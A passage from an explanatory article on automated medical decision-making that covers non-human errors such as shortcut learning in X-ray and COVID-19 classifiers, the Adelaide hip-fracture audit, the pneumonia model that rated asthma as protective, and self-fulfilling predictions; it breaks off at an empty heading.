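# Automated decisions in healthcare and the errors that human clinicians would not make

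## What it means for a machine to decide in medicine, and what a non-human error is

Automated decision-making in healthcare is the use of software to make decisions that doctors, transplant services and insurers used to make themselves, such as whether a scan shows disease, how much of a drug to give, who gets the next donor liver, and when an insurer stops paying for a nursing home. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, but much of it now consists of learned systems, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. Learned systems can be very accurate, but they make some mistakes for reasons that would never mislead a person. Those mistakes matter more as fewer clinicians check each decision.

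Consider two ways of misreading an X-ray. Krupinski and colleagues, whose experiments *Fatigue in radiology* reviews, asked 40 radiologists and trainees to look for broken bones in a series of 60 cases before and after a day of ordinary clinical work. After work they reported more fatigue and eye strain, and they read slightly worse. Their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a reader rates a random film with a fracture as more suspicious than a random film without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

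*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a different kind of error, made by programs that read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Researchers swapped the small markers that tell left from right between films from infected and uninfected patients. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when a film carried the marker more common among the positive films, and fell when it carried the other marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. A tired radiologist might miss an infection, but no radiologist would diagnose one from the marker at the edge of the film. The marker carried some information because its style varied with the collection that a film came from. A clue like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, is called a shortcut.

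### From advice to decision

Most medical software that people call AI is decision support, which advises a clinician who makes the decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* gives the example of a program that classifies a photographed skin lesion as benign or malignant, while the doctor looks at both the lesion and the classification. Partly automated systems decide themselves but ask for human input in certain instances. Handing a case to a human because it falls outside what the system may decide is called escalation. Fully automated systems decide without human input. The American billing codes for medical services make a similar division. According to *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, they sort services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous by how much of the physician's work the machine does. An assistive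 service only detects relevant data and saves the physician no work.

A finer scale, due to Sheridan and summarised in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, has ten levels, from full control by the user to a machine that acts without informing anyone. The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most to a patient. At level 5 the system acts once the user approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a set time. A system is autonomous if its output takes effect for a patient without a clinician approving that individual decision. Level 6 already meets this definition, because the system can act when a busy doctor has simply not responded in time. At lower levels, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it sufficiently, can make a program classed as decision support work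 much like an autonomous one.

Autonomy in this sense applies to a task, never to a doctor's whole job. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, and describe the imaging programs now in hospitals as assistants whose output a physician confirms or rejects. This description fits most radiology departments, but it leaves out the systems that read eye scans without a doctor and Utah's 2026 trials of prescribing by AI.

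What the machine decides matters as well as how freely it decides. A diagnosis is a claim about the patient's body, and a later scan or operation can often show whether it was right. A treatment decision is harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Moving one patient up the waiting list for a liver moves another down, so an allocation error also affects a second patient. Insurance decisions determine only who pays, but for a patient who can't pay, a denial may have the same effect as refusing treatment.

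### How a learned system gets to an answer

A hip-fracture program from Adelaide is a good example because its developers published an unusually frank account of its mistakes. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the program against radiologists and then examined its errors one by one. They knew of no earlier audit of a medical AI system.

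Building such a program starts with records for which the answer is already known, in this case 45,786 X-ray images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of them with a fracture. The engineers also need a target, the quantity the system must predict, which here is fracture or no fracture. The program turns the brightness values of an image $x$ into a single score $f(x)$ through 172 layers of arithmetic. At first the scores are meaningless. Training compares each score with the known answer $y$, which is 1 for a fracture and 0 for none, and repeatedly adjusts the program's internal weights to make the average gap between $f(x)$ and $y$ small across the collection. People then choose a threshold $t$, which was 0.62 in Adelaide, and the program reports a fracture whenever $f(x) \geq t$.

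No step in this process describes a fracture, so the model can use anything in the records that narrows the gap. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) compares this to a toddler with a shape-sorting toy whose blocks also differ in colour. The child may learn that red goes in the round hole, and fail with the next toy. AHRQ also gives the example of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If most sepsis cases in the old records came from intensive care, the model may tie its prediction to the hospital unit and underrate a sick patient on an ordinary ward. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports a model whose AUC dropped to 0.52, close to guessing, once the patient and hospital variables it had relied on were balanced.

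The outcome a system predicts can also be the wrong one, even when its inputs are sound. Hospitals record death, cost and survival, but each is only a stand-in for what a clinician wants to know. For example, a system that perfectly predicts next year's bills may still be a poor guide to who is ill.

Two figures describe how well the finished program performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used 200 hips with fractures and 200 without:

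| | Program reports a fracture | Program reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 191 | 9 | 200 |
| No fracture | 1 | 199 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 191 out of 200, or 95.5%, and specificity is 199 out of 200, or 99.5%. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it helps the program catch more fractures but also causes more false alarms.

A program's errors also depend on where it is used. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran the unchanged program on films from Stanford, sensitivity fell to 75%, missing 10 of 40 fractures. The program could still tell broken hips from sound ones almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.980 against 0.994 in Adelaide, but its scores had shifted downwards as a group. The researchers judged that the original threshold of 0.62 would have made it clinically unusable at Stanford. To get sensitivity back above 95%, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001,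 which gave a specificity of 87.8%. A score of 0.62 therefore does not mean a 62% chance of a fracture.

### Errors that a clinician would not make

A non-human error is an error whose cause would not mislead a competent clinician who had the same information. This definition is awkward to apply because the cause of a program's answer is spread across many numerical weights, so in practice people rely on signs to judge whether an error is non-human.

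One sign of a non-human error is that the answer changes when something medically irrelevant changes. The marker swap is a clear example, mostly because its control ruled out the possibility that any disturbance of the film would move the odds as much. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce answers word by word, can fail in a related way. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites work in which the accuracy of such models shifted when researchers reordered clinically identical information. The sign isn't infallible, because people's answers to opinion polls also change with the wording of the question, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*.

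Another sign of a non-human error is that it looks absurd to a clinician. The Adelaide program missed a highly displaced fracture, in which the broken parts had moved well out of position, and its developers called this an "inhuman error". They guessed that the program missed it because the displaced pieces happened to form something like an intact Shenton's line, a smooth curve near the hip that radiologists also check. Heat maps of the program's activity tended to highlight part of this line. They almost never highlighted the outer edge of the bone, even in films that the program got right, and in this film that edge was plainly broken. Heat maps have known failings, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that one error isn't enough to establish the cause.

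A program can also repeat the same fault in patient after patient with the same feature. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) calls this a failure mode, a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. The Adelaide test set contained six hips with abnormal bone, from Paget's disease or a badly deformed femoral head. The program got three of them wrong, out of ten mistakes in total, though its error rate across all films was 2.5%. This is a hint at most, because six is a very small sample and such bones might trouble a radiologist too. Still, a program's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that runs the same version, not just one clinician's patients.

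Schneier and Sanders, writing about the LLMs of early 2025, describe nearly the opposite pattern, in which errors come seemingly at random, don't cluster around difficult topics, and are stated as confidently as right answers. Amoei and colleagues also report that repeated runs on identical input can give inconsistent answers. The two opposing accounts can both be right, because an error that depends on an unmonitored feature looks random until someone sorts the cases by that feature. LLMs also usually generate text with some element of chance, which adds real randomness. Repetition of an error is therefore decent evidence of a non-human cause in an image classifier, but the lack of repetition in a chatbot's mistakes is only weak evidence against one.

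There is good reason to expect humans and programs to make different errors when reading medical images. Liu and colleagues attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to perception, which fails when the finding is faint, the reader doesn't search the whole image, or finding one abnormality makes the reader less likely to find a second. A program processes the whole image every time, but it lacks the background knowledge to distinguish variation caused by disease from variation caused by the scanner.

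### Comparing the two on the same cases

An accuracy figure does not show any of this. To see it, someone has to give the same cases separately to the system and to an unaided clinician, then sort the results. Amoei and colleagues list four outcomes: both are right, only the model is wrong (a model-only error), only the clinician is wrong (a clinician-only error), or both are wrong (a shared error).

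Suppose a clinician gets 10 cases in 100 wrong. A program that gets the same 10 wrong is 90% accurate but useless as a second check. An equally accurate program that gets 10 different cases wrong could in principle catch all of the clinician's errors, but if it decided alone, it would make 10 errors that the clinician would have avoided.

In real comparisons, the errors of machines and clinicians partly overlap. *Musculoskeletal radiologist-level performance by using deep learning for detection of scaphoid fractures* compared an algorithm with five specialist radiologists at finding fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. They did about equally well, with an AUC of 0.88 for the algorithm and an average of 0.87 for the radiologists. The algorithm made 29 mistakes, 6 of which none of the radiologists made. There were 23 cases that most of the radiologists got wrong, and the algorithm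 got 12 of those right. It takes a further calculation to tell whether an overlap is larger than chance would produce. For LLMs, Amoei and colleagues knew of no published four-way breakdown (both right, both wrong, only the LLM wrong, only the clinician wrong) from a hospital's own cases.

Whether an error is non-human depends on its cause, which the four outcomes don't record. They record only who was wrong, so a model-only error may have an ordinary cause, as when the program misses a faint crack that the radiologist catches. Among the fracture types in the Adelaide test, subtle fractures were the only group in which the radiologists had the higher AUC (0.982 against 0.964, on just nine films), and the difficulty of seeing such fractures is enough to explain a miss. A shared error can also be non-human on the program's side. A program might clear a film because of a marker, while the doctor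 clears it because she is at the end of a shift and overlooks the crack. Liu and colleagues would count even a correct answer as an algorithmic error if the program plainly reached it by a flawed route, since the same flaw could produce a wrong answer for the next patient.

### The case for automation

Human clinicians harm many patients through diagnostic error. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because a clinician missed a dangerous disease or diagnosed it late. A little under half of these are deaths. The paper multiplies the yearly number of new cases of major vascular events, infections and cancers by published rates of error and harm, then scales the result up to all diseases. The case numbers date from 2012 to 2014, and some of the error rates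 come from other countries. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more conservative assumptions give 549,000. The total leaves out harm from overdiagnosis and needless testing. The range is wide, but much narrower than that of earlier estimates, which ran from 40,000 to 4 million.

AHRQ has suggested that clinicians may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients in American emergency departments, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that this number is extrapolated from four small studies done outside the United States. Direct counts are smaller and more reliable. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients (15%), with major harm in five. The exact national total is unknown, but there is clearly much room for improvement.

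Fatigue is the usual explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues that *Errors in Radiology* describes, 29% of the major errors in trainees' overnight reports fell in the last two hours of a 12-hour shift, which is a sixth of the time. Yet *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which covers 360 specialists and more than a million women, found no fall in cancer detection as a specialist worked through 200 women's mammograms without a proper break. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection* (Huhtanen and colleagues, 2023) found no significant overall rise in errors on evening or night shifts, though trainees did make more at night. These results suggest that fatigue hurts trainees at night much more than it hurts screening specialists. Time of day also doesn't explain every error. The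 readers in Huhtanen's study had a sensitivity of 0.86 for abnormalities in limb X-rays, so they missed about one in seven.

Human readings can also be inconsistent. Obuchowicz and colleagues note that even experienced radiologists may interpret the same finding differently, whereas image classifiers can assess lesions more reproducibly. Radiologists are short of time, too. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a growing workload that unavoidably leads to hurried reading, and a survey in which 47% of radiologists reported burnout. Where a hospital has too few readers, it may be fairer to compare an autonomous system with a rushed or late reading than with a specialist's best work.

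A non-human error is not necessarily worse than a human one. The Adelaide program missed nine fractures in 200, including its strange failures, and the best radiologist was scored as missing eleven. The scoring was hard on the radiologists because it counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a miss, though in a hospital an unsure radiologist would order another scan. When the researchers counted such answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.985, close to the program's 0.994.

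How bad an error is depends on how often it happens, how much harm it does and whether anyone catches it in time. Liu and colleagues rank risks on these factors, but warn that the resulting number only puts risks in order and doesn't measure safety. The Adelaide auditors scored severity from minor to catastrophic, and frequency from at most once in six months to several times a day. They left out the chance of detection because most of the risks they listed would have been hard to catch in the clinical routine of the time.

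The chance of catching an error depends largely on who is looking. In decision support, an emergency doctor looking at the film would probably notice a badly displaced hip fracture whatever the program reported, so absurd errors are more likely to be caught. She is less likely to notice a faint fracture that a tired colleague would also overlook, and such misses may do more harm in total if they are common enough. In an autonomous system, nobody looks at the film before the decision takes effect, so absurd errors reach the patient as easily as subtle ones.

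## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. One of their programs produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors would find this absurd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Yet the rule matched the hospital records, so the team could not have found the fault by measuring the program's accuracy.

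The project aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to treat at home, not to automate the decision. Pneumonia led to over 900,000 American hospital admissions in 1987, at a cost of more than $3 billion, and patients with mild cases are usually more comfortable at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a doctor who is unsure about sending a patient home and consults the model, ideally on a piece of paper. The team's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients whom the model rated as low-risk.

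### The records and the models

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models using the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 findings from the start of the patient's stay, such as age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray results. The models predicted death in hospital, which occurred in about 11% of the patients. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

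Some of these models are much easier to understand than others. Logistic regression gives each finding a weight, adds up the weighted findings and converts the total into a probability. A rule learner produces statements such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death". A neural network passes the findings through layers of adjustable weights, and this one had about 600 weights. The 1997 paper warns that people can't easily inspect such a network or add medical knowledge to it.

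Because the purpose was to choose patients for home care, the researchers counted how many of the predicted survivors died. Seven of the models could identify the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, and at most about two of them died. When the models selected the safest three tenths, fewer than 1.5% died with every model. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other throughout. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish logistic regression from another model.

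The evidence that the neural network was much more accurate therefore depends on a second set of records. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the records of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, including some whom doctors had treated at home. The neural network had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression. Part of this gap may be an accident, because logistic regression had scored 0.828 when the team fitted it to fewer patients. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the method of selecting variables for the regression might explain the drop. The rule learner reached 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the neural network, so using it instead may have reduced accuracy very little.

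### How the team found the rule

The 1995 and 1997 papers don't include the asthma rule. The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. It is a recollection of work done two decades earlier, but the team also fitted a new model to the 14,199 records and found the same pattern.

According to the paper, asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for intensive care to demonstrate it. Admission decisions may also have contributed. The records covered only hospital patients, and if doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than other people, the asthma patients in the records were less ill to begin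 with. Under either explanation, clinicians' caution about asthma produced the low death rate.

The team noticed the problem because people could read the rule learner's rules. They reasoned that the neural network must contain the same pattern, although nobody could see it in the weights. They knew of ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or asthma patients from the training records, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home.

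They therefore did not use the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The regression model also rated asthma as protective, but the team could simply change its weight on asthma from negative to positive, or to zero.

### Confounding by treatment

An invented example shows how the rule arises. Suppose that without intensive care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 12% of those without it. Because doctors know asthma is dangerous, they send all the asthma patients to intensive care, which cuts their risk of death by 70%, to 6%. The other patients receive ordinary care, and 12% of them die. In the records, asthma therefore appears to halve the risk of death.

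Suppose a system sends home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 8%. The asthma patients go home without the intensive care that kept their risk at 6%. Their risk returns to 20%, so 200 of every 1,000 die instead of 60.

The reversal doesn't require doctors to treat every asthma patient this way. If a share $s$ of them goes to intensive care, the recorded risk in per cent is

$$6s + 20(1-s) = 20 - 14s,$$

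which falls below 12 once $s$ is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. With a smaller share, asthma still looks dangerous, but less dangerous than it is.

This distortion is called confounding by treatment, because the recorded outcome already reflects the care the patient received. The model estimates $P(\text{death} \mid x)$, the risk for a patient with findings $x$ under whatever care hospitals usually gave such patients. But the decision depends on the patient's risk if she goes home. Testing on held-back records can't distinguish these two risks, because the test patients also received the usual care. In the invented example, a prediction of 6% is correct for the asthma patients in the test set.

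Cooper and colleagues, who did the original research, acknowledged in 1997 that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption clearly fails for patients with asthma.

The same assumption supports the financial case for the neural network in the 2005 paper. At one threshold, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome, meaning death, a severe complication or certain kinds of admission to intensive care. Doctors sent home 280, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. From the difference in admissions, Cooper and colleagues estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year for American emergency patients. But 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues argue that the network took many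 patient characteristics into account, but that doesn't fully answer the difficulty, because a model that includes asthma as an input can still go wrong if it doesn't account for treatment.

Counting some intensive care admissions as bad outcomes probably helped a little. If doctors rescued an asthma patient from respiratory failure, her case would count as a dire outcome in the 2005 data but only as a survival in the 1997 data.

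### A model that a doctor can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the opaque ones in which a doctor could still find an asthma rule. They used an additive model, which gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much one finding raises or lowers the risk score, and each $f_{ij}$, drawn as a coloured map, does the same for a pair of findings. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, which the software chose from 1,035 possible pairs.

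A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. If everything else is average, being under 50 lowers the score by 0.27 and the risk to about 8%, while being 86 raises the score by 0.35 and the risk to about 14%. Logistic regression also adds up separate contributions, but it usually uses a straight line or a set of fixed categories for each finding, whereas these curves can follow the shape of the data.

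The readable model had an AUC of 0.857 on the 1997 test patients. Two opaque methods, boosted trees and random forests, scored 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843. These differences are small, but they suggest that a readable model need not be less accurate.

The graph for asthma sloped downwards, so a doctor could spot the problem and either delete the term or redraw it. In two other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph showed a fault in the records. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

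Editing has limits, however. In the invented example, the asthma term contributes −0.76 to the score. Deleting it raises the predicted risk for asthma patients from 6% to 12%, still far below the true 20%. The correct contribution is +0.61, but a doctor would have to get that number from knowledge outside the records.

Removing asthma and refitting the model may also leave part of the pattern in place, because related findings can take over some of asthma's effect. The 46 findings included wheezing, for example, and a count of the patient's diseases that included asthma.

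Distortions are hardest to find when the risk curve still slopes in the expected direction. Very low blood pressure, for instance, should raise the predicted risk. If it also prompts doctors to treat a patient urgently, the curve will understate the danger of leaving her untreated, but a reader who checks only for surprising results will miss the error because the curve looks reasonable.

### Must a doctor be able to understand the model?

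The best-known case for using only models that people can read in high-stakes decisions is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards may not match what the model computes, and that readable models are often just as accurate. The philosopher Alex John London takes the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and London thinks good evidence that a system works for its purpose matters more to them than an account of its inner workings.

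The pneumonia case supports Rudin in two ways. The team found the asthma rule only because one of the models was readable, and the additive model of 2015 lost no accuracy on these records. But opacity didn't cause the error, since logistic regression and the rule learner had it too. Readability helps only if somebody reads the model and knows enough medicine to object. According to Caruana and colleagues, the original team never recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain. The remedy also doesn't carry over easily to images. The hip-fracture program from Adelaide works from pixel brightness, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel.

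London's argument depends on what counts as validation. Doctors could rely on aspirin because they could observce what happened to people who took it. A high AUC on old records isn't comparable evidence, because the model had no part in treating those patients. A trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 would come closer. It would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model's advice, then compare their patients' outcomes. The 2005 paper cites a partial precedent, a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians the output of a different mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

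A trial of the unedited neural network might well have revealed the asthma problem, but only if the researchers had looked at asthma patients separately, since good average results can hide harm to a small group. Those patients would also have been harmed while the trial ran. Reading the rules took much less time and put nobody at risk. The case is therefore a good reason to inspect a model before a trial whenever possible, but not to skip the trial.

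Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that medical systems should be both thoroughly validated and interpretable. They also criticize most "decision support" for giving the doctor a finished conclusion and using explanations mainly to justify it. Such an explanation would offer little protection against the pneumonia model's error. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" accurately explains the prediction, but it helps only a doctor who questions it, which clinicians in some experiments failed to do.

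### Predictions that make themselves true

If a hospital had acted on the asthma rule, it would eventually have seen the error in its figures, because the model would have predicted a death rate of 6% and the actual rate would have been nearer 20%. Other harmful predictions cannot be detected this way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients once doctors act on it and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well.

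In another invented example, a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients, and its model correctly rates one group as high-risk. The treatment is burdensome, so the hospital stops giving it to that group, reasoning that most of them die anyway.

| | Everyone treated | High-risk group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 high-risk patients | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths per 100 low-risk patients | 20 | 20 |
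| AUC of the model | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Twenty more patients in every 100 die in the high-risk group, and the model's AUC goes up. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, published in 2025, describes how this might happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in this group. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO, and for the same reason the hospital won't find out if the technology improves enough to save them.

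*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions that change a patient's outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, a patient who would have died anyway still dies, but now from the withdrawal. Her record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so doctors cannot learn from it whether treatment would have worked. The paper treats this loss of learning as the core problem with self-fulfilling predictions, even when they change no one's outcome.

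Checking calibration, or comparing predicted risks with actual death rates, does better than AUC in the invented example. The model predicted 60 deaths per 100 high-risk patients, and 80 occurred. But if developers respond by refitting the model to the new records, it will predict 80% and make withholding treatment look even more reasonable. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model is useless for making decisions if it stays well calibrated both before and after its introduction. If doctors had used it to change care in a way that affected outcomes, the death rates would have moved away from the predictions.

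A better approach is to predict what would happen under a given treatment. A pneumonia model built this way would give two risks for the same patient, one if she goes home and another if she enters hospital. Cooper and colleagues had already planned such models in 1997, using records that included patients treated at home.

These predictions need records of similar patients who received each treatment, and the records must include the information doctors used to choose the treatment. In the asthma example, every asthma patient went to intensive care, so no method could recover the 20% from the data. If doctors had sent a few asthma patients home, they would probably have picked the mildest cases, and unless the records showed how mild these were, the estimated risk at home would be too low. Systems that learn sepsis treatment from records of past care have the same problem.

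Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would avoid this problem. Cooper and colleagues ruled that out as unethical because it would send home some severely ill patients whom their doctors would have admitted.

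## X-ray and skin classifiers that relied on clues unrelated to disease

An image classifier has no rules that doctors can read, like the one that exposed the asthma problem. If its score depends on something other than the disease, people may not notice until the classifier fails or a researcher tests for it.

### How a classifier comes to recognise the hospital

Some hospitals treat far more severe illness than others, and staff use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The resulting images differ by hospital and machine in details such as the style of the side marker, the patient's position and the contrast. During training, a classifier learns to use any detail that helps it predict the known diagnoses. Its score for an X-ray therefore depends partly on which hospital or machine produced the image and how common the disease is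 among patients X-rayed there.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured this effect with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

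The network's AUC of 0.931 came from scoring Mount Sinai and NIH images together. When the researchers scored each hospital separately, the AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so the results don't show that the network worked well at the hospitals it was trained on and failed only in Indiana.

A little probability explains why. Let $D$ stand for pneumonia, $h$ for the hospital and $\ell$ for the appearance of the lungs. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, then

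$$\log\frac{P(D\mid \ell,h)}{P(\text{no }D\mid \ell,h)} = \log\frac{P(D\mid h)}{P(\text{no }D\mid h)} + \log\frac{P(\ell\mid D)}{P(\ell\mid \text{no }D)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the hospital, and the second only on the lungs. Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times higher for a Mount Sinai film than for an NIH film. Knowing the hospital therefore helps a great deal in ranking films from both hospitals together, but not at all in ranking films from one hospital, since the first term is the same for all of them.

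Ranking films only by the hospital they came from is enough to get a good score for detecting pneumonia. If a share $a$ of the pneumonia films comes from Mount Sinai and a share $b$ of the other films comes from NIH, ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gives an AUC of $(a+b)/2$. Here $a$ is about 0.91 and $b$ about 0.80, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked their test films this way, without using the images.

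A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart misidentified the source of only 14 of 30,450 X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue, but the network could identify the source without it. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

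Building a separate program for each hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Another network distinguished portable films taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 films. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a program could also use the department as a clue to the disease.

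Zech and colleagues tested whether the network used the hospital as a clue because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC on Indiana films |
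|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the network scored on films from those hospitals, and it generally did worse on films from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the gap nearly vanished, but the network no longer scored as well on the training hospitals' films. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia. The pattern at the training hospitals is much more certain, and is probably the study's best evidence that the network used the hospital a film came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

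### COVID-19 classifiers

The pandemic produced an extreme version of this problem because few hospitals had large collections of films from both infected and uninfected patients. Developers often took the positive films from one source and the negative films from another, which the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, calls "worst-case confounding". If no source supplies both kinds of film, a program can get every answer right by identifying the source, without learning anything about the disease.

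In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 on such a mixture of chest X-rays. The negative films came from NIH, and the positive ones from an online collection drawn partly from figures in scientific publications. The networks had an AUC of 0.992 on new films from these sources but 0.76 on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing scores 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over chance. Networks trained on the Valencia films fell from 0.995 on films from that region to 0.70 on films from the first sources. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Valencia data because its positive and negative films came from the same region.

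In the published example, replacing the marker on an uninfected patient's film raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the prediction significantly. The classifiers may have used some real signs of disease too. When the researchers trained image-generating networks to make negative films look positive, these networks changed the lungs as well as the markers. Still, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

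In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) trained four networks on positive films from one collection and negative films from another, then tested them with the sources reversed. With one arrangement of the collections, the networks detected only 4–8% of the infected patients, far worse than guessing, because they were sorting the films by source. With the opposite arrangement, they detected 42–80%. When the researchers trained the networks on positive and negative films from a single source, sensitivity was 59–71%, which is probably closer to what such programs could do.

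These classifiers probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the faulty programs, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for care or only for research.

### Ink and chest drains

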